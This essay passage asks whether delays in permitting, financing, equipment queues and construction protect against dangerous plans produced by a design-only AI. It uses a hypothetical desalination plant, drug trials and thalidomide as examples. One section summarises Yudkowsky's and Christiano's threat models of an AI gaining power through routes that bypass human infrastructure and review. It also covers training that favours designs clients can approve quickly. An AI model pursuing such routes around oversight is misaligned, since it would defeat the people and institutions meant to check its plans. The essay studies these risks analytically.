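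The Breakthrough Institute then expanded its analysis to more than 1,400 cases in *The Procedural Hangover*. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years. Biber replied in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that even this estimate may be too high, because the legal database behind it omits many cases that settle. Biber also objected that the study covers only projects that went to court. Developers may improve a project to avoid a lawsuit, and the data would not show this deterrent effect.

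A better approach is to take every project of a given type and compare the ones that faced lawsuits with the ones that did not. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) did this for wind, solar and geothermal plants. Opponents had challenged 12 of the 32 solar projects with impact statements and 8 of the 16 wind projects. According to the version corrected in October, challenged projects took an average of 41.2 months from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 for unchallenged ones. The original July version had reported that challenged wind and solar projects took about 15 months longer to start operating, and REGlobal's *Barriers to building energy infrastructure in US* still repeats that result.

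Lawsuits may still cause delays, because the near-tie combines two large differences in opposite directions. Challenged wind projects were about 16 months slower, and challenged solar projects were about 15 months faster. Fraas and colleagues consider the sample too small for a meaningful statistical analysis. The comparison also leaves out terminated projects, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, and court challenges helped to end three of those.

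The averages may be so close partly because developers often kept building. Trial courts usually ruled in about a year and appeals took at least two more, but four of the 12 challenged solar projects were already operating when the appeals courts made their final decisions. This matters more to the safety argument than the averages do, because time in court adds to the lead time only if a judge or a nervous lender halts the work.

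Shorter reviews may also lead to more litigation. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on an impact statement were less likely to face a challenge to it. When the Obama administration hurried a group of renewable projects through review, opponents sued over ten solar and three wind projects, partly on the grounds that the reviews were inadequate. If that pattern is general, cutting review time could leave the total delay much the same, with more of it spent disputing the paperwork and less spent studying the project. Opponents and their experts read a plan closely, but they are looking for arguments that will win in court.

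### Drug approval

A company with a new drug first runs laboratory and animal studies, which show roughly what dose is toxic and which organs it harms. It then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people and must wait 30 days, nearly all of which is review time. If the FDA does not object in that time, the trial can go ahead once an ethics board agrees. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, cannot be built until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

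Trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they test it on up to a few hundred patients over several months to two years. In Phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

The company then submits the results. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA takes 60 days to check the application, then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. If the FDA misses that target, the drug remains unapproved. The process commonly takes six to ten years from the first human dose to approval.

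The FDA has to decide whether a drug is safe for its intended use and whether there is "substantial evidence" that it works. In practice, reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks for a particular group of patients.

Drug trials also involve waiting, since companies pause between phases to raise money and recruiting patients can be very slow. But for much of the period, people are taking the drug while doctors record what happens to them, which makes this delay different in kind from the others.

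A permit reviewer works from the applicant's description. Spending longer on it reveals more of the problems visible in it, with diminishing returns, but can't reveal facts the applicant left out. A drug trial can reveal dangers nobody thought to ask about, because doctors observe patients taking the drug and record heart attacks, rashes and falls whether or not anyone expected the drug to cause them. In the earlier model's terms, a trial raises coverage as well as the detection rate.

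How much a trial can reveal depends on its size. If a side effect strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that at least one case appears among *n* patients is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a phase 1 trial with 100 people has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case, and a phase 3 trial with 3,000 people on the drug has a 95 per cent chance. If it strikes one in 10,000, even the larger trial has only a 26 per cent chance. Researchers may also fail to recognise a case as a side effect. One heart attack among 3,000 middle-aged patients would not be unusual, so they need a comparison group.

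A clinical trial's length matters separately from the number of patients. If a drug damages the liver only after two years, a one-year trial will miss the damage however many patients take part. A faster reader could shorten a permit review without losing anything, but couldn't shorten the two years needed to detect this harm.

Clinical trials also limit harm while researchers test for it. Only a few dozen people are exposed at first, and in many large trials an independent committee monitors the results and can recommend stopping early. Engineers often cannot test big projects this way. They cannot, for example, try out a dam on a small group of people first.

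### The desalination plant under each system

| System | Typical duration before the reforms | Question asked | Dangers outside the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | About 4 years for the Vogtle licences; 6 years to certify NuScale's design | Is there reasonable assurance of adequate protection? | Harm from how customers use the power; in hearings, anything a rule or certification has settled |
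| Environmental impact statement | Median of 2.2 to 3.6 years, depending on the year | What are the significant effects, and what are the alternatives? | Faults in equipment that nobody connects with an environmental effect |
| Drug approval | Commonly 6 to 10 years from the first human dose | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for these patients? | Harms too rare or too slow for the trials; patients unlike those in the trials |

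If the plant were in the United States and needed a federal permit for its seawater intake, the agency would probably have to do an environmental review. Its staff would study fish larvae, salty wastewater and alternatives such as a pipeline. They would consider electricity in terms of annual consumption and the resulting emissions. A regional blackout is arguably an effect on the human environment, so a member of the public could raise it, but they would have to think of it during the comment period, using a published document that does not contain the restart logic. Opponents could then litigate the harm to fish larvae for three years without anyone examining the controller's files.

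A nuclear-style review would come closer to finding the fault. The utility would have to explain how the plant responds to a list of accidents, and for reactors such a list normally includes loss of outside power. Reviewers would finally see the restart logic. But they would be checking whether the plant stays safe when the grid fails, and it does, because the controller was written to protect the membranes in that situation. The danger is to the grid, from the plant. An engineer reading the logic might well ask how the plant affects the grid, but the procedure would not require it.

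Under a drug-style trial, the utility would start with one group of pumps drawing perhaps 3 megawatts, record everything, and add the rest in stages. The first ordinary voltage sag would show the pumps dropping out and coming back together, at a scale too small to hurt anyone. Seeing the full swings would take longer if the utility waited for bad conditions. If the dangerous combination of a storm, a lost line and few running generators occurs on one night in 1,000, a year of operation would have only a 31 per cent chance of including one. Engineers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can deliberately lower the voltage to one group of pumps and see what happens that afternoon.

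## How long financing, purchasing and construction take, and who checks the plan

A project with all its permits still has to be financed, equipped and built. Private companies control most of the time this takes, except where a government is the buyer. These companies seldom have a legal duty to check the whole plan for danger to the public, but some examine it closely anyway because they could lose money.

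### Project finance

In project finance, a parent company sets up a separate company to build and own the plant. The new company borrows most of the cost and repays the loan from what the plant earns. If the plant fails, the lenders can usually seize it and its contracts but not the parent's other assets, so the lenders have a strong reason to check the plan first. There are no official figures on how long these private deals take, but a year would not be unusual for a large plant, with much of that time spent negotiating contracts.

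Lenders hire an independent engineer, who answers to them even though the borrower normally pays the fee. Before the loan is final, the engineer reviews the design, construction contract, budget and schedule, and checks whether the technology has worked elsewhere. During construction, the engineer visits the site and must certify progress before the lenders release each instalment, so the engineer can stop a payment by refusing to certify the work.

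But the engineer's job is to protect the loan. The lenders look at repayment, cost, and whether the permits and contracts would survive a challenge. They consider harm to outsiders only as a possible liability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the desalination plant has a 5 per cent chance of causing a blackout during the life of the loan, and that the blackout would cost the region $2 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. The project company has $50 million of liability insurance and owns nothing except the plant, on which the lenders have first claim, so the victims could never collect most of what they lost. The lenders would lose money if the plant had to shut for months, but only a small fraction of what the region would lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Stricter liability law does little to solve it, because the company still would not have the $2 billion.

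### The Equator Principles

Many banks also consider harm to outsiders for its own sake, under a voluntary framework called the Equator Principles. Ten institutions adopted it in 2003 and the 101st joined in November 2019, according to Conventus Law (2020). Banks sort projects into three categories. Category A is for projects that could do serious harm that is varied, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B is for limited harm that the owner can mostly reverse, and category C is for little or no harm.

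An independent consultant reviews the environmental and social assessment of every category A project, and of category B projects "as appropriate", according to e3co's *The Equator Principles Evolving to EP4* (2024). The Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 7* explains that the consultant must have expertise in the kinds of risk the project poses and can propose an action plan to fix shortcomings. The borrower must promise compliance in the loan documents, and independent monitoring continues after the loan closes, according to projectfinance.law's *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance*.

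This is real review by someone whose job is to think about other people, but its coverage is limited. The consultant for a desalination plant would probably be an expert on coastal ecology or on communities that lose their land, and would have no more reason than the planning office to ask for the restart logic. As in environmental review, a plan that looks harmless may also get a lighter review, because the bank chooses the category. e3co, itself a consultancy, points out that a bank needs a good understanding of a category B project's impacts before it can justify narrowing the review. The bank would normally get that understanding from the review itself.

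The framework also relies on governments. *The Equator Principles* lists "designated countries" that the Equator Principles Association considers to have robust laws and institutions for protecting people and the environment. In those countries, banks mainly check that the project complies with local law, so a bank's review is likely to have the same gaps as the local permits.

### Companies that do not need a project loan

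The Equator Principles apply to project loans and to some corporate loans for a particular project. The latest version lowered the threshold for those corporate loans from $100 million to $50 million, according to the National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next*. The principles don't cover venture capital. A venture investor buys part of a young company, expects most of these investments to fail, and can lose no more than the amount invested. The investor studies the founders, the market and whether the technology could work, often within weeks. Later funding rounds depend mostly on growth.

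A company that pays from its own cash may have no outside financier to review the plan. Its own engineers review it, and they may be very good, but they work for the people who want it built. But victims of a $2 billion blackout could collect damages from a rich company, so its managers have more reason to look for faults in the plan than the owners of a thinly funded project company, who have less to lose.

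The largest technology companies long paid for their data centres mainly from their own cash. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimated that their capital spending in 2026 would absorb almost all their operating cash, and that AI companies had issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Dow Jones, in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), put AI-related bonds from the big cloud companies at more than $305 billion for 2026. So outsiders are now supplying much more of the money, but most of them never hire an independent engineer. Someone who buys an ordinary corporate bond lends to the whole company and cares whether it can repay, which hardly depends on the design of one building.

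In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the Bank put the big cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. The Bank was concerned about trouble spreading through the financial system, not about engineering, but the same features also weaken scrutiny of the projects being financed. An investor several contracts away from a data centre knows little about it, has little power to demand changes, and may assume that somebody closer has checked it. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that then spends the money on its chips. The chip maker may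 understand the equipment better than any bank, but it also profits if the project goes ahead.

### Waiting for equipment

Most large plants need at least one big transformer to connect to the grid, and many new power stations need gas turbines. Factories cannot keep up with orders for either.

As recently as 2020, buyers waited only months for a transformer, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. The industry survey in the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found waits of up to four years for large transformers, and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) gives the same upper figure for the United States. The average wait is two to three years, according to the IEA's 2026 report. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment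 Market Outlook* reports that most units take more than 12 months and the largest take more than 24.

The IEA and Utility Dive both put the wait for a large gas turbine at about five years, and Utility Dive puts the wait for a small one at 18 to 36 months. Mitsubishi Power's regional head also gave five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). EUCI puts the wait for Siemens Energy's turbines at about three years.

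Almost all of this time is spent in a queue. The buyer reserves a production slot, pays a deposit and waits while the factory builds other people's machines. The manufacturer does some engineering for each order because large transformers are nearly custom-made, with about 1.3 built per design according to ARPA-E (2026), the US energy department's research agency. The manufacturer's engineers work out how to make a transformer with the right voltage and capacity, which probably takes a few months of a wait that lasts years. They have no reason to check how the pumps it powers will behave in a storm.

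The wait for a transformer may not delay the project. If the utility orders its transformer in month 4 and waits 36 months, it arrives in month 40. If the permits and foundations also take until then, the backlog adds nothing to the lead time. A rich buyer can also shorten the wait. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that customers were still willing to pay extra for faster delivery. Manufacturers are expanding too, and Rystad counts nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity due in 2026. If manufacturers catch up with demand, project timetables could shorten by years without any regulator having considered whether that was safe.

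A long wait can also make a fault harder to correct. A buyer who has paid for a production slot and settled the specification will be reluctant to accept, two years later, that the plant needs a different transformer.

The IEA's 2026 report says grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, and part of that time goes on detailed studies of whether the grid can safely absorb the project. Of all the reviews, these studies have the best chance of catching the restart fault, but the engineers who do them are badly overloaded. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users waiting to connect grew from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the applications still take up engineers' time, so a longer queue may mean less scrutiny of each plan. Some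 grid operators now demand larger deposits to drive out speculative applications, which could shorten the wait and leave engineers more time to study the serious ones.

### Weapons programmes

Governments buying weapons take even longer, but they do much more testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months (11 years). Another 17 that had not yet delivered one expected to take an average of 149 months (just over 12 years). The GAO thinks that average will rise, partly because it leaves out six programmes that have no new delivery date.

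Weapons programmes spend some of those years finding faults. The GAO lists poor test results, software deficiencies and immature technology among the causes of delay. Defence Department policy also requires cybersecurity testing in which specialists attack the system under realistic conditions. Few civilian projects pay anyone to look for weaknesses that the designers did not list. But the testers mainly check whether the weapon will work and survive, not whether it would be dangerous to have.

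The 12-year average is also a poor guide to the fastest programmes. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. A capable design-only AI might well prefer proven components because they make a plan more likely to work. Such a plan would move through the system faster than most.

### Construction

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected some of the best data on construction. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007. The dams took an average of 8.6 years to build. Eight in ten finished late, and the average schedule overrun was 44 per cent. Delays are normal in other projects too. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent of the projects in a database of more than 16,000 met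 both their budget and their schedule.

If the desalination plant were due to take 24 months to build, a 44 per cent overrun would add between ten and eleven months. It would be unwise to count on that extra time, because a fifth of the dams were not late and some builders work much faster than average. The cause of an overrun matters as well. The data count all lost time as delay, but a crew that digs into weaker rock than the geologists expected learns something about the design, while a crew waiting for a late transformer does not.

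Flyvbjerg advises planning slowly and building quickly, because engineers can correct a mistake cheaply while it is still on paper or in a simulation. A project run that way might take less time in total and still get more useful review, if the planners use the extra time to test the design and not just to argue over the budget.

### What tests reveal that documents cannot

Engineers usually commission a plant in stages, testing equipment at the factory, then on site without load, then one section of the plant at a time, and finally the whole plant together. Running a machine reveals its actual settings, which may differ from those in the documents. If a technician has changed a restart delay from 30 seconds to zero, a test will reveal the change even if the drawings still show 30.

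The early stages can miss problems that arise from how parts interact. Suppose the controls supplier connects the plant's controller to a computer that imitates the grid and plays it a recording of a voltage sag. The controller stops the pumps and restarts them when the voltage recovers, as specified, and passes the test. But the recorded voltage can't respond to the pumps, so the test can't show how restarting them affects the grid. A second test of the same controller, which might also take an afternoon, can expose the fault if the computer recalculates the voltage every time the pumps stop or start. The restart then pulls the voltage down and the pumps stop again, so the voltage swings show up in the test.

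Real loads can change just as abruptly. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power draw of servers in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. A meter on the running equipment would show these swings at once, but a form that records only peak demand would not.

Companies can run such tests before the end. The GAO found that leading companies repeat cycles of modelling, testing and redesign while they are still developing a product. The controls supplier could run the second test as soon as the software exists, long before any pumps are installed.

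### Which of the delays contain review

| Step | Time it can take | What people examine | Review or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project loan | Perhaps a year | Repayment, cost, legal risk, some environmental and social harm | Both |
| Company cash or ordinary bonds | Little added time | The company's finances | Little of either |
| Large transformer or gas turbine | 2 to 5 years | Whether the machine fits the order | Almost all waiting |
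| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Effects on the grid | Both, with long waits |
| Major US weapon | 11 to 12 years on average | Whether it works and survives attack | Both, with extensive testing |
| Construction | 8.6 years on average for large dams | Whether the work matches the drawings | Mostly checks on workmanship |
| Commissioning | Weeks or months | How the plant behaves | Mostly review, but late |

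The order of the steps matters too. If the supplier finds the restart fault in month 20 and the factory backlog delays the transformer until month 40, the utility has 20 months to fix the design before it can connect the plant. If the supplier first runs the test in month 45, the backlog has already ended without giving the utility any time to fix the fault. The utility could get more protection from the same wait by paying for the controller test before the transformer arrives.

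## Which plans pass through slow steps and which do not

The desalination plant would face nearly every kind of delay a project can face. It needs a stretch of coast, several permits, a loan, a large transformer and a grid connection, so it is close to the best case for relying on delays as a safeguard. Many plans that people could request from a design-only AI would need none of those things, so the first premise, that dangerous plans pass through slow steps, is false for them.

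### Sorting plans by what they need

| What the plan needs | Examples | What takes the time | Who looks at the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large site | Dam, desalination plant | Permits and construction, usually years | Planners, environmental regulators, neighbours |
| Regulated materials | Reactor fuel, explosives | Licences and controls on sale | The authority responsible for the material |
| Outside capital | Wind farm with a project loan | Negotiation, perhaps a year | Lenders and their engineer |
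| Scarce equipment | Gas power station | Factory backlogs of two to five years | Almost nobody |
| None of these | Software update, small laboratory study, new settings in a running plant | The owner's own procedures, from hours to months | The owner's staff |

Permits, financing and procurement mostly run in parallel, so a plan that needs several of them is delayed as long as the slowest one takes. A plan that needs none of them can go ahead as soon as its owner is ready.

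Of these slow steps, only the controls on regulated materials exist because of the danger. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at least to some extent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and there is no easy way around that. They add that a biological attack also depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so suppliers can screen orders and governments can track who has the dangerous materials. But a list of controlled materials includes only those already recognised as dangerous. A new compound designed by an AI would not be on it, which is presumably why they also suggest using AI to assess the risks of new compounds.

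### Size, legal category and danger

Suppose the controls supplier, rather than the city, asks the AI how to protect the membranes when the voltage sags. The supplier gets the same restart logic and sends it as a software update to ten plants already running on one regional grid. The update doesn't involve any planner, lender or transformer factory. Together the plants draw 600 megawatts, ten times the load of the new plant, so the voltage swings would probably be worse.

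Suppose the supplier takes two months to release the update and could cancel it within a day of hearing about the fault. In the earlier toy model, with the same coverage and detection rate, the probability that people catch the fault in time is just under 0.08, compared with 0.73 for the new plant. The supplier could raise that probability considerably by updating one plant first and watching it for a few months, but no outside authority requires this. It could also withdraw the update after a blackout, which is easier than rebuilding a plant but doesn't help the people who already lost power.

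Laws base the level of review on a plan's size because an official has to set that level before anyone has reviewed the plan, when its danger is still unknown. The application already lists the plan's megawatts, cost and site area. NERC's draft definition of a computing load and the Equator Principles both use thresholds of this kind. Size is a reasonable proxy for a dam's danger, since a bigger dam holds back more water, but it is a poor guide to software or a laboratory study, where a few people with ordinary equipment might produce something with very large effects.

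Legal categories also tend to be based on past accidents. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation stopped them, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. They also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. If an AI's design is dangerous in a new way, there may well be no rule that covers it yet.

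The law treats changes inside an existing facility as a separate category. The site already has its permits and the owner already has the equipment, so regulators often let the owner decide whether a modification is big enough to need new approval. The owner of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California replaced its steam generators largely under such a rule. New laws are adding more exemptions.

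Public opposition can slow a project that the law would allow. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people feel the effects of a nuclear accident locally, and that the resulting backlash severely held back nuclear power in many countries. Neighbours oppose dangers they can picture, such as a meltdown or dead fish on a beach, but few would think of a restart setting.

### Reactors in China and the United States

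The same type of plan can also take very different amounts of time in different countries. Reactor construction is a good example because it has a clear start and finish, usually the first pouring of structural concrete and the beginning of commercial operation.

| Reactor | Design | First concrete | Commercial operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 |
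| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 |
| Fuqing 5, China | Hualong One | May 2015 | January 2021 | 5.7 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | Hualong One | October 2019 | January 2025 | 5.2 |

The two AP1000s took almost equally long, so location does not fully explain the time taken. That design was new to builders in both countries. China then built the first unit of its own Hualong One design in under six years, with an experienced workforce and a steady flow of orders. Its cabinet, the State Council, approved at least ten reactors in each year from 2022 to 2025. In the United States, companies have started and finished only two reactors this century, both at Vogtle. Vogtle 3 took more than 15 years from its licence application.

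If a plan's dangers could cross borders, protection depends on the shortest lead time among the countries willing to build it. Slow permitting in Georgia gives no protection against a project in another country. If the harm would stay local, the slower country is better off, because it can learn from the faster one. China's Sanmen 1 reactor had been running for nearly five years when Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia with the same basic design, entered service. That was long enough for some faults in the design to appear.

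Going from five years to ten also adds little protection in the toy model. A country that takes five years to build but has slightly better reviewers would be safer than one that takes ten.

### Does slow adoption of AI make its plans slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas comes mainly from software that helps organisations make decisions about people. They examined about 50 such uses, including predicting who will commit a crime and which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool, made by the health software company Epic to give early warning of sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was meant to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that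 safety already limits how fast such areas adopt AI, often through regulators, and they predict that it will continue to. Their analysis excludes military AI.

A hospital that installs a sepsis alarm must trust the software with part of a decision. A design-only AI requires much less trust at the start, since an engineer can request a drawing, check it as far as time allows and submit it like any other, without the planning office having to adopt the AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine, citing a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones.

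The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies must build robots or refit factories, but does not consider them insurmountable. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in roughly these cases. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could safely expand road testing only after the previous round had gone well. Designing the cars faster would not have removed that limit. Similarly, AI-made plans could reach permit offices very quickly and in large numbers, but the big ones would wait as long as anyone else's.

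Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slowness to stop people who mean harm. Their later essay answers *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology, so the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Anyone who cites them in support of implementation friction as a general defence is therefore claiming more than they do.

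In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they accept that slowing things down "can buy valuable time". But by November 2026 they had launched a research organisation to study the bottlenecks, partly to find out which ones should be removed. Their example is drug testing, where they ask what prevents computer simulation from replacing some trials and how regulators could work differently. This would be good for patients if the simulations were accurate. But it would also replace observation of people taking the drug with a model that contains only what its makers put into it, and that observation is what made drug trials so much better than permits at revealing unexpected harm.

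*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. It also argues that recent events contradict some of their predictions about capability, such as the prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. These objections considerably weaken the claim that AI is normal. They weaken the argument about friction less, because it requires only that permit offices, lenders and builders stay slow.

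### Plans that need no slow channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most dangerous plans would not go through permitting, financing or procurement. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argues that a capable enough system with even a modest connection to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. His example is molecular machinery that copies itself. Such a plan would need no building site, loan or transformer, so a five-year queue for a grid connection would not delay it.

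Yudkowsky also argues that people could not spot the danger by reading the plan. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air came out, because the design uses physics that nobody then knew. A reviewer might similarly lack the knowledge to understand an AI's design, in which case more time would not help much.

The first argument is mainly about an AI that has its own aims and looks for a route people cannot block. An AI without such aims would have no reason to prefer that route, though a client might ask for it. The second argument also applies to a perfectly honest AI.

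Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the story leaves out the weaker systems that would come first. Developers train AI systems to produce impressive work, so before one could design self-copying molecular machines, others would have produced something slightly less impressive. By then, people would have seen these advances and would have far better technology and AI help of their own. Christiano also says that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies this belief as the main difference between its author's outlook and Christiano's.

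The restart fault gives some support to both sides. Checking for it takes an afternoon, far less work than designing the plant, but the reviewer has to think of checking. Christiano's rule works well when the reviewer knows what to ask. When nobody does, a trial can sometimes reveal the problem anyway. Drug regulators have approved medicines whose mechanism nobody understood, because they could see what happened to the patients. A similar trial of an AI's design would help if the danger appeared at small scale and early enough to act on, but it would be no use if nobody could recover from the plan's first serious failure.

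An authority could also refuse any design that its engineers cannot understand. Yudkowsky objects that if people can work out all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI is weaker than they are in that field. This matters a great deal for the task he has in mind, preventing everyone else in the world from building a dangerous AI. But a city that wants drinking water can manage with a plant that its engineers understand, perhaps with running costs a few per cent higher. Most ordinary projects can therefore afford the rule, but it needs an authority to apply it, and plans that face little friction often have no such authority.

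Christiano also doesn't expect physical friction to help much in the worst case. He thinks a takeover would probably take less than a year longer if AI only did research and development than if it controlled robots everywhere. This is discouraging for design-only AI, which is close to the research and development case.

How much weight to give this depends on how different future technology will be. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written jointly by the two sides, sets out both forecasts. The *AI 2027* side, known for its fast-moving scenario, expects AI to transform the world within ten years, possibly with tiny factories that build with molecules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth. If they are right, most large plans will still need concrete and electrical transformers, though the updates to pump software would still get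 through quickly.

### When clients choose the fastest plan

Dangerous plans could also end up on the quick routes without any AI or person intending it. Suppose the city's utility asks for a desalination plant and the AI returns ten designs, all at an acceptable price, including one that refits an old plant with existing permits. The director wants water before the next drought, so she asks which design could win approval soonest, and the utility builds that one. Part of approval time is review time, so a client who regularly picks the quickest plan will tend to pick one that reviewers have examined less.

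The toy model gives an idea of how strong this could be. Assume that the lead times of the available designs are spread evenly between 12 and 60 months, and that every design is equally likely to hide a dangerous flaw. Coverage, the detection rate and the stopping time are the same as for the five-year project. If the client picks the fastest of *n* designs, the expected lead time is 12 + 48/(*n* + 1) months. Averaging over the possible lead times gives the chance that people stop the plan in time if it is dangerous:

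| Designs to choose from | Expected lead time of the fastest, in months | Chance of stopping it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.02 |

An engineering firm might offer a client three designs, because each one costs money to draw up. An AI could offer a hundred for little more than the price of one. The permit rules and the three-year average are the same in the top and bottom rows, but the protection is lost because clients no longer build the average design and choose faster ones instead.

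The assumption that every design is equally risky may be wrong. A plan may win approval quickly because it uses proven pumps, stores no dangerous chemicals and gives reviewers little to question. The fastest plan is then also one of the safest, and the director's habit does some good. Whether selecting for speed is harmful depends on why the plan was fast. If the designer submitted test results that answered the reviewers' questions early, the plan probably just spent less time waiting. If the plan qualified for a lighter review, nobody can infer from its speed whether it is safe.

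Training could also favor quick designs before the client sees any. Drexler warned that an AI rewarded for good results has a reason to raise the chance that the client accepts its advice. If clients mostly accept designs that they can build soon, a developer who trains on their choices will get a system that offers quick designs first, even if the system doesn't know what permits are for.

Competition also pushes companies to remove slow steps. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when a person must approve every AI decision, usually either the person ends up rubber-stamping them or a less safe rival wins the business. A utility that insists on keeping the slow steps may lose its contract to a company that doesn't.

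Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars is the best evidence that companies can also lose in the market by moving too fast. Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. They think the safety records helped cause these outcomes. By contrast, they say, it is very hard to trace a harm from social media to a particular product, and companies there have suffered much less for neglecting safety. A blackout would be more like a car crash, since investigators could compare the grid's records with the pumps' and probably find the cause within weeks. But if salty waste water slowly killed the seagrass in the bay, the utility could blame warmer seas or the fishing fleet for years, and other cities would go on choosing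 the same quick design.

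## Whether longer review finds more dangers

Spending years in approvals makes a plan safer only if someone finds the danger in that time. A longer review might find more dangers because reviewers have more hours to read, because someone thinks of a better question, or because evidence arrives from people already using what the plan proposes. A government can get more reading hours by hiring more reviewers, and perhaps better questions by choosing different reviewers, but it can get evidence from use only if someone else uses the same thing first.

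### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell asked the US FDA to approve thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there the month before. She recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy one for a beginner.

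Under the law at the time, approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, so a reviewer who wanted more time had to list specific deficiencies. Kelsey and her two colleagues on the case, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found deficiencies. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, which might be why it seemed so safe in them. Kelsey objected that the reports from about thirty doctors were mostly testimonials and did not support the company's claims. When Merrell sent more information, the reviewers found more gaps.

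Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in the arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Doctors in Europe already knew about this nerve damage, but the FDA did not. Kelsey asked Merrell for proof of safety, and then asked about pregnancy. Researchers had recently learned that fetuses and newborns could not break down some drugs as adults do, and a pregnant woman might take a sleeping pill for months. Merrell would not run a study but offered to put a warning on the label.

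Kelsey remained more concerned about the nerve damage and did not expect missing limbs. She described the agency's objections as largely theoretical. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects, which greatly surprised Kelsey. Thousands of children abroad had been born with deformities. In the United States the FDA found about 17 cases, although Kelsey thought poor records and unrecognised miscarriages might hide others.

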